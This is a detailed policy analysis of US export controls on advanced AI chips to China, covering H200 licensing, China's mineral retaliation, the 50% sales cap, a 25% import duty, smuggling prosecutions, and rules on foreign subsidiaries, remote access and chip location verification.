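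Refusing to sell finished chips gives Huawei more customers, but refusing to sell HBM and chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can make for them. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so refusing to sell one more H200 probably adds little to its incentive to improve. Alibaba's example suggests that sales would not remove the incentive either, since the company was releasing its own training and inference chip, the Zhenwu 810E, while seeking H200s in early 2026.

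### When Beijing retaliates

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. It also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which go into some chips and infrared equipment.

| Washington's action | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|
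| 2 December 2024: restricts exports of HBM | The next day, bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 29 September 2025: extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries | On 9 October, announces sweeping controls on rare earths |
| November 2025: refuses to allow sales of the B30A | Suspends mineral controls under a truce it had already agreed |
| 16 November 2026: restricts remote access to AI chips | Threatens countermeasures, then extends a suspension of mineral controls for two months |

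The October 2025 controls copied an American method. They required foreign companies to seek China's permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its subsidiaries rule and cut some tariffs.

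Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and tariffs were part of the dispute throughout. But both sharp responses followed measures that hurt Chinese companies broadly or made it harder for them to produce chips. Washington's refusal to allow sales of the B30A, one product for one market, did not lead to new mineral controls. The risk of retaliation is therefore a weak reason to approve an individual licence, though a better reason to think carefully before issuing a sweeping new rule.

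Beijing's response to the remote-access rule was mild by its own standards. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended its expiring suspension of the 2024 export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The previous suspension lasted a year, but the new one runs only to 27 January 2027, so Beijing can reconsider soon. A separate ban on exports to American military users remained in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

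Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing is holding back because it sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes her saying that China "needs to stop this spiral". If she is right, Beijing's restraint could end if Trump lost interest in a deal or Congress limited what he could offer.

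### Did chip sales buy anything?

The H20 is the best candidate for a chip sale that won a concession from Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington had agreed to resume sales as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, and China's magnet exports recovered that summer. But the recovery began before the H20 announcement, and Washington had also lifted restrictions on chip-design software, so nobody can say how much the H20 contributed. Beijing still announced much broader rare-earth controls in October.

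Trump allowed the H200 sales about five weeks after Busan, and neither government announced a concession in return. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed in September to extend the truce to 10 January 2027. By the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, China was on track to meet its soybean purchase pledge but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, and China had not freed either of two Americans Washington considers wrongfully detained, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

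A former Chinese foreign ministry official, Shen Weizhong, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. Delivering slowly leaves Beijing with something to withhold if Washington gets tougher. If Washington approves a large chip sale at the start of such a deal, it has less to withhold later because it can't recall chips that have already arrived.

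Supporters can answer that the benefit was the truce itself, and that without the H200 China might have cut off minerals altogether. That is possible, but if H200 sales kept the minerals flowing, we might have expected trouble when Nvidia stopped shipping in November. Instead, Beijing extended its suspension of mineral export controls a week later. It had been restricting H200 imports itself, so it presumably did not see the halt as much of a loss.

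Chinese negotiators seem to value other concessions more than finished chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a change that would help Huawei make more of its own chips. Washington therefore has little leverage if it offers finished chips and much more if it offers the materials and machines to make them, but American officials have the most reason to keep their controls on those materials and machines.

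### What trading does to the security argument

The United States tells other countries that it restricts AI chips to protect national security. Bargaining with those restrictions makes this harder to believe. China's commerce ministry already accuses Washington of stretching the concept of security, and granting a chip licence in exchange for soybean purchases would seem to prove it right. Governments such as those of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies have given up sales of chipmaking machines partly at Washington's request, might also ask why their companies should keep forgoing those sales.

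Trading away an export control can be consistent with protecting security. Countries give up weapons in arms-control treaties when they get something of similar military value. Rare earths go into American missiles and aircraft, so an official could coherently accept a somewhat stronger Chinese AI industry in exchange for a dependable supply. Making the same concession for Chinese purchases of American farm goods would be much harder to justify on security grounds.

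The truce may also have weakened controls that were never openly part of it. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The department had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. If the two people are right, Beijing obtained a pause in new listings without giving up its leverage over minerals, and a buyer's absence from the list is now weaker evidence that it poses no security risk.

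## Setting the conditions of a sale

The White House considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market and overwhelming Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). A person familiar with the talks said Trump chose the H200 because Huawei already offered systems that performed about as well, which seemed to lower the risk.

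### The choices

| Condition | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | The largest possible compute advantage | Buyers smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and Washington has nothing to offer in talks |
| Performance ceiling | The lead in the best chips | Buyers make up for quality with numbers, and designers aim just below the limit |
| Cap on numbers | The balance of total compute | Officials may tie the cap to the wrong quantity |
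| Approved buyers only | Distance from known military and intelligence users | Buyers resell chips, rent out time or publish their models |
| Charge on sales | Government revenue | It raises the price but does not limit the quantity |
| Renting instead of selling | The power to cut a customer off | The customer keeps whatever it has trained |

A ban, which Congress is considering for newer chips, is easier to enforce than any of the other options. If no H200 may enter China, every H200 found there is evidence of a crime. Once BIS licenses some, investigators have to work out which ones are legal.

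Of these conditions, a charge does the least for security. If the buyer bears a 25% charge, money that would have bought 100 chips buys 80. Even that overstates the effect in China, where an unofficial seller was recently asking more than $100,000 per H200. A charge of about $6,000 per chip would deter few buyers willing to pay that much.

A data centre that rents out chips can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, whereas a seller loses that power once it delivers the chips. The threat works best against a company that runs models for the public and needs the chips every day. A lab that rents chips for three months to train a model can download the weights, and losing access after that would do it little harm.

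The Trump administration has licensed sales of older chips to China while restricting Chinese companies' rental of the newest ones. The policy makes some sense because the rented chips include Blackwells. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

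### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security combined several of these conditions. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet nine requirements, most of them certifications about the chip, the American market and the buyer. Otherwise, the application faces a presumption of denial.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits. The cut-down B30A has a TPP of 27,000 and fails, but only because of its 4-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic it would score about 18,000, so Nvidia might be tempted to make a Blackwell chip without the 4-bit circuits. A requirement that the chip already be on sale in the United States would prevent this, but it appears only in the rule's summary, which isn't binding. The cap on the number of chips sold would also partly prevent this, because the cap is zero for a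 chip that no American has bought.

The exporter then certifies that the sale will not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for American users. Taken literally, this would block most sales whenever supply is tight. But the capacity clause covers only foundries, which make processors, and not the memory makers that supply HBM. The delay clause does cover a memory shortage, but only for the exporter's own customers. If Nvidia bought HBM for Chinese orders and AMD's American customers had to wait as a result, Nvidia could still truthfully certify the sale.

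The customer clauses bar military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and anyone on the Entity List from receiving the chips or using them remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. It must also list any intended cloud users that are located, or have a parent company, in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. For a company such as Alibaba, which rents computing mainly to other Chinese companies, that could mean naming nearly everyone who will use the chips.

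A buyer that rents out computing must also agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS permits it. Alibaba often publishes its models' weights, and doing so for a model trained on licensed H200s would seem to break this promise. The rule does not mention open publication, so it is unclear whether BIS would enforce the restriction against it. If BIS did, the PLA could not simply download those models.

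Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must check each shipment in the country before export. It may test a sample instead of every chip. The check confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said, but not where they go after export.

These rules apply only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A presumption of denial still covers chips sent to China from other countries and chips sold to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. It would apply to an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, and to one shipped to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. That makes it harder to interpret James's report that most of each company's American allowance must stay outside the mainland. One possibility is that those chips would go to Hong Kong, which American export rules have treated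 as part of China since 2020.

### The 50 percent cap

The rule limits a chip's total exports to China and Macau to half the amount that its maker has shipped to users in the United States. BIS describes the limit in units in its introduction and in TPP in the binding text. For a single model of chip, both measures give the same limit. If American users have received 2 million H200s, their combined TPP is 2 million × 15,832, or about 31.7 billion. Half of that is about 15.8 billion, the TPP of 1 million H200s. If 400,000 have already gone to China, another 600,000 may be exported there.

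The cap is based on all American shipments since the chip went on sale, so it never falls, even when American companies retire their old chips. Suppose Americans bought 900,000 H200s in 2024, 1 million in 2025 and only 100,000 in 2026, because by then they preferred Blackwells. China could still buy its full 1 million in 2026, ten times what Americans bought that year.

Each chip model also has its own cap on sales to China. The H100 qualifies too, and for every two that Americans bought, one more chip can be sold to China. AMD's chips raise the total further.

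The larger problem is that the cap takes no account of how much compute China already has. Let *R* be the ratio of American to Chinese installed compute, and let *f* be the share of American compute that consists of chips eligible for sale. If China buys everything the cap allows, the ratio becomes:

1 ÷ (1/*R* + *f*/2)

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts *R* at about 10.

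| Eligible chips as a share of American compute | American advantage after China buys up to the cap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 times |
| 10% | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 5.0 times |
| 40% | 3.3 times |

These figures assume that the chips all arrive at once and don't replace any Chinese chips. A bigger lead gives little extra protection. If *R* were 20 and eligible chips made up 20% of American compute, the advantage would fall from 20 to 6.7.

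Defenders of the cap can fairly point out that *f* is shrinking. If American compute grows as fast as the world's, about 3.3-fold a year, and Americans buy few more of the old chips, *f* would fall from 20% to 6% within a year. The cap is therefore most dangerous if China buys quickly. If BIS raised the performance limits to allow Blackwells, *f* would jump and the cap would become much looser.

AI Frontiers estimates that the cap could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales. If those chips were added to Huawei's expected output for 2026, Nvidia's annual production would be 8 times the Chinese total, compared with 26 times Huawei's output alone.

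### Collecting the 25 percent

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Heritage Foundation's *The Export Taxation Clause* traces the ban to southern delegates at the Constitutional Convention, who feared that an export tax would fall mostly on their farm economies. The Cato Institute explains that the Supreme Court reads the clause broadly, as barring any tax that directly burdens exports. The Court does allow fees that pay for a government service, but that exception would do little to justify a charge of $6,000 a chip, because a licence for 75,000 H200s would then bring in $450 million, far more than reviewing the application could cost.

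Trump first tried taking a direct share of revenue, letting Nvidia and AMD sell weaker chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds. Reason's *Trump administration plans to tax more American companies on overseas sales* (2025) noted that a statute bars the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from charging a fee for an export licence.

For the H200, the government used an import duty instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January rule requires testing in the United States, so Nvidia must import them before sending them to China. Those imports are subject to a 25% duty under *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), a proclamation Trump signed the day before the rule took effect. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict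 imports that threaten national security.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and government, but none of these exemptions covers a chip bound for China. Importers who re-export goods can usually reclaim most of the duty, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation forbids it. The testing must also take place inside US customs territory, so Nvidia cannot do it in a foreign-trade zone, which goods can normally pass through duty-free.

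Fritz, who heads a Swiss trade-monitoring foundation, argues in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (2026) that the arrangement has the economic effect of an export tax but not the legal form. Fritz points out that no American factory makes the H200 or MI325X, so the duty protects no domestic producer. The government could use the same method on medicines or minerals by requiring American testing before re-export.

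In court, the government could argue that the duty is charged when the chips enter the country, and that the Constitution plainly permits import duties. A challenger would reply that the exemptions cover almost every American use, so the duty singles out exports, and that the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it. The challenger seems to have the better argument on substance. But the natural plaintiffs are Nvidia and AMD, which need licences from the government they would be suing, and Nvidia publicly welcomed the arrangement.

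The government may also collect less than 25% of the sale price. Customs officials charge duty on a chip's value at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese buyer pays. If they accepted a value of $10,000 for an H200 that sold for $24,000, the duty would be $2,500 instead of $6,000. So $600 million is roughly the most the government would collect on a $2.4 billion sale.

### What BIS approved

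Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish details of the applications for AI chips. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips in 21 applications. BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips, or about 26%, by 11 May. EconoTimes lists the main buyers.

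| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video app | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These add up to 572,000 chips, so about 308,000 went to buyers that EconoTimes does not name. The number 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that BIS limited how many chips each supplier could sell to each buyer, although the published rule contains no such limit. ByteDance and Tencent each got 150,000 by using both suppliers.

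If AMD's 300,000 chips were all MI325Xs, then under the 50% cap AMD must have shipped at least 600,000 of that model to American users. Outsiders cannot check this because AMD doesn't publish unit sales. The approvals also cover somewhat more computing power than they would if every chip were an H200, since 300,000 MI325Xs are equivalent to nearly 400,000 H200s.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Nvidia told the Associated Press that its limited shipments were legal and that BIS had authorised them.

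One approval shows how paper checks on buyers can fail. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, which is on an American blacklist. The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List but does not automatically exclude companies with ties to them. BIS had a broader rule covering majority-owned subsidiaries, but Washington suspended it as part of the 2025 truce with Beijing.

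An approval is only permission to ship. The customer still has to order, a laboratory has to test the batch, the importer has to pay the duty and Beijing has to let the chips in. In its best quarter under the licences, Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 100,000 H200s, about a ninth of the number approved by May. Nvidia said it stopped shipping despite having approvals. BIS licences normally last four years, so many of the undelivered chips could still go to China if Nvidia and Beijing changed their minds and BIS did not revoke the licences.

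### Pressure on the licensing staff

Two of the three unnamed people who alleged that Jeffrey Kessler rushed H200 approvals also said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). If that is true, it matters more than the speed of the approvals. The other departments can appeal a decision, but the review protects little if BIS treats their objections as a formality.

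A day after that report, a BIS spokesperson responded to the committee's release of the records. In the statement, which Huamani and Rugaber quote, the spokesperson defended the department's "long track record of transparency with Congress" and said the January rule had added significant security requirements, but did not address the claims about Kessler.

Other evidence suggests that licensing was slow. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, citing Bloomberg, describes heavy staff losses, waits of several months and Kessler's insistence on reviewing nearly every application himself. Nvidia says its review took more than six months. Both accounts could be true, since an official who had let a backlog build up might later press staff to clear it. The alleged pressure came in the months before November, so it may have affected few of the approvals in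 the committee's records, which end in May.

### Tying sales to China's own chips

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the current limits with two others. BIS would approve only chips that perform about as well as the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, and it would cap the number sold to keep American compute at a chosen multiple of China's, perhaps 8 or 9. The idea partly revives policy from before 2022, when Washington generally tried to stay a generation or two ahead. After that, the Biden administration sought the largest lead it could get.

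The limit on quality is appealing because faster American progress would no longer automatically mean better chips for China. But it is hard to define. According to AI Frontiers' figures, the H200 has 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, so it would exceed the limit. The H20 would also exceed it, despite its weak processor, because its memory is faster than the 910C's. The old A100 would fall within the limit. Officials would also have to choose between comparing chips and comparing systems. Trump reportedly thought the H200 was safe because Huawei had comparable systems, which it builds by linking hundreds of weaker chips.

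Limiting sales to chips no better than Huawei's would do little by itself, so the limit on quantity matters more. Because Huawei sells everything it makes, even an American chip that only matched Huawei's would add its full computing power to China's total.

Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents installed. The table shows how many could go to China before the ratio fell to each target. AI Frontiers estimates that the true ratio is between 9 and 12.

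| True ratio today | Target of 10 | Target of 9 | Target of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | None | 278,000 |
| 10 | None | 222,000 | 500,000 |
| 12 | 333,000 | 556,000 | 833,000 |

The target of 10 comes from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China. Under his proposal, sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below 10 and could resume when it rose above 10. In this example, every allowance in the table is smaller than the number of chips BIS had approved by May.

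The allowances also depend heavily on estimates that nobody can make precisely. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. At the 910C's peak speed, the difference equals about 470,000 H100-equivalents, more than most of the allowances in the table. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that one bad estimate could allow or block a year's orders.

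A fixed ratio could also permit surprisingly large sales as American compute grows. If American compute grew 3.3-fold in a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents would become 66 million, and a target ratio of 9 would let China have 7.3 million. China's initial 2 million plus Huawei's 2026 output would come to about 2.9 million. American companies could sell China the remaining 4.4 million or so in a year, more than all the chips in the 21 applications.

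A ratio makes sense if the official fears that Chinese companies will overtake American ones. It offers less protection against uses that need a fixed amount of computing, such as designing a weapon or training a model that can attack computer networks, because China could reach that amount even if the ratio stayed the same.

AI Frontiers says the choice of ratio should depend on which mistake would be worse, selling too many chips or too few. From a security standpoint, selling too many is harder to fix because BIS cannot recover chips already installed in China. It can approve a delayed sale a few months later, though Nvidia may have lost the customer by then. This difference favours a cautious ratio and small allowances that BIS revises every quarter.

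## Checking where the chips go and who uses them

A cap on licensed sales limits China's computing power only if most American chips reach Chinese users through licences. Some reach them in other ways. A buyer in a permitted country can send chips on to China, which is called diversion. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can buy chips and keep them abroad. A Chinese company can also rent chips that someone else owns in another country. Diversion has been illegal throughout. BIS long held that renting needed no licence, and confusion over an abandoned rule led some companies to believe that subsidiaries needed none either.

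### Estimates of smuggling

Customs agencies cannot count the chips they miss, so researchers estimate smuggling from the deals that come to light. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on press investigations and signs of open resale inside China, neither of which can show how many smuggling networks remain undiscovered. The range is wide enough to change the policy, because 10,000 chips would cover the PLA's known needs but add little to China's total, while 300,000 H100s would equal a third of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

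Later estimates suggest a larger trade. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Assuming each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that is about 20,000 chips.

Nanos and colleagues give a higher figure still, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 with its share of servers, networking and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. That is more computing power than BIS had approved for sale to China by May 2026, although smugglers would have built it up over several years.

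Even so, smugglers have not met Chinese demand. The unofficial price of an H200 server in China tripled in a year, which would not have happened if smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted.

### What prosecutors have shown

The largest American case began in March 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun had conspired to send American-assembled servers to China. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and Chang was also affiliated with it. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, values the Nvidia technology involved at $2.5 billion.

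On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, to the case (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants used another company to hide the real customers and, in some cases, showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. They also allege that Liaw pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to hurry. Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating.

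Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, and the Justice Department describes Shao and Chang as fugitives, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*.

Sun's plea is good evidence that a scheme existed. No jury has yet tested the claims about the other defendants, the full $2.5 billion or the final customers. In an earlier Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. American courts have therefore established some smuggling on a commercial scale.

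The cases are a poor guide to the total. At $50,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, or roughly 5% of the number implied by Nanos and colleagues. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade or that estimate is too high. Prosecutors also tend to bring cases they can win, and they can prove that a server went to China without proving what anyone did with it there.

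### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and then bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites more recent reports that put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion.

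The December indictment describes Megaspeed as a company that claims to sell legitimate cloud services but "also facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged to ship them to China and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. They also say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

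Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal investigation. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of involvement either. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

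Officials and Nvidia had reasons for concern long before the indictment. Megaspeed was new, had Chinese origins and placed very large orders. The Commerce Department began investigating it for possible diversion in 2024, but Nvidia did not put it on its no-sale list until June 2025. An investigation does not by itself stop a company from buying chips. BIS could have required licences for sales to Megaspeed in the meantime, although that would have alerted the company.

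Huang told senators that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes, according to Fortune. He also told lawmakers that Nvidia found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Both statements can be true, but an inspection that leaves boxes unopened is weak evidence that the right chips are inside. Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which Oreskovic reports continued after the blacklisting. The indictment does not accuse her of wrongdoing. The relationship matters to export policy because BIS relies partly on sellers to vet their customers, and a seller's assurance is less reliable if its chief executive has a personal tie to the customer.

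The blacklisting may also have come too late to do much. In July 2025, a month later, Liaw allegedly texted Shao to order 256 servers quickly, which would contain 2,048 chips at eight per server. If prosecutors are right that Shao was buying for Megaspeed under other names, a list that covered only orders from Megaspeed would not have blocked those purchases.

Huang's defence was that diversion is hard to control because it probably happens at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia does sell many of its chips to server makers, which sell to others, so it often has no contract with the final user. But it could require server makers to tell it where each server goes, and stop supplying any that did not.

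### Foreign subsidiaries

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies even if the company itself is located elsewhere, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explains how this became unclear. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its worldwide licensing system, and four months later BIS decided not to enforce that system. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied, and BIS said it had applied all along.

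Some officials were apparently less sure. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the administration argued internally about whether its own policy had opened a gap. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington two days before the guidance.

BIS treated the requirement as existing law, so the guidance needed no start date. For the same reason, companies that sold to subsidiaries without a licence in the previous year may have broken the law. They could reply that BIS's own announcement had misled them.

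Until BIS gives further notice, the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using or servicing chips already delivered. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase. A subsidiary that bought Blackwells during the confusion might therefore be able to keep running them.

The subsidiary requirement also depends on who is buying, so it does not stop Chinese-owned companies from selling. Aivres, a Californian server maker, is not on the Entity List, but its Chinese owner, Inspur, has been since 2023. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of Blackwell computers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026). The newspaper found that Chinese customers,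 including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. The subsidiary requirement would not have applied if the data centres that received them had no Chinese parent. Nvidia said that it does not support diversion and works with partners to ensure that sales comply with the rules.

### Renting chips abroad

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company could legally rent thousands of Blackwell chips in Malaysia even though it could not buy them.

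The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 restricts this indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. Data centres, foundries and chip exporters must carry out what the rule calls "robust due diligence" on their customers.

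That threshold, equal to about 760 H200s or 222 B300s, prevents the largest training runs but still allows useful ones. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. A cluster just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months. But V3 dates from 2024, and training a leading model now takes much more computing.

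Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by dividing a customer's work between two buildings. What counts as linked is one of the main open questions. Two separate sites, each renting 700 H200s to the same Chinese company, might both be legal until someone connects them, and the operator would then need to notice that its legal position had changed.

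The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Lutnick judged that these countries carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exclusion if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a Malaysian one to expand in Malaysia, which could push local companies towards Huawei.

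The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could change the terms. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. A generous reading of the exception could help a company such as ByteDance. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge, so some operators may face a dispute over business that BIS's old advice seemed to permit.

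### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a licence for renting out remote access to chips, even if no chips are shipped or transferred.

The difference matters most for chips inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents H200s in a Virginia data centre, nobody has exported them, so the November rule does not appear to apply. For foreign data centres full of chips bought years ago, the rule relies mostly on the threat of refusing them new chips, which is less of a worry for operators with no plans to expand.

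The act would let BIS require licences but leave it to decide which chips, customers and quantities needed one. A very broad rule could cover a Chinese airline's booking system, while a narrow one would leave today's gaps open. American cloud companies would also lose some business to foreign rivals that BIS would find harder to police. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law.

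### Checking a chip's location

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would allow advanced AI chips to be exported only if they had a way to verify their location. Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with its location check. The Commerce Department would also have to study further security features that it might require later.

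The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = 300,000 km/s × response time ÷ 2

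Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds. The signal travels at most 300,000 kilometres per second and has to go there and back, so the chip must be within 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres. Sanya, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China. Its owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

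A slow reply proves much less, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and signing takes time. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to respond could be in Shanghai or in a badly connected building in Johor. The check also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so even with a server next door, a chip there would have to respond within about a millisecond to show that it was not in China.

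Chips that never connect to the internet cannot respond to the check, and some military and commercial users have good reasons to keep their systems offline. BIS would have to decide how long a chip could go without responding before its owner had to explain. The check also fails if someone extracts the secret key from the hardware. It does not show who is using a chip, so a chip in Johor would pass even if its only customer were in Beijing.

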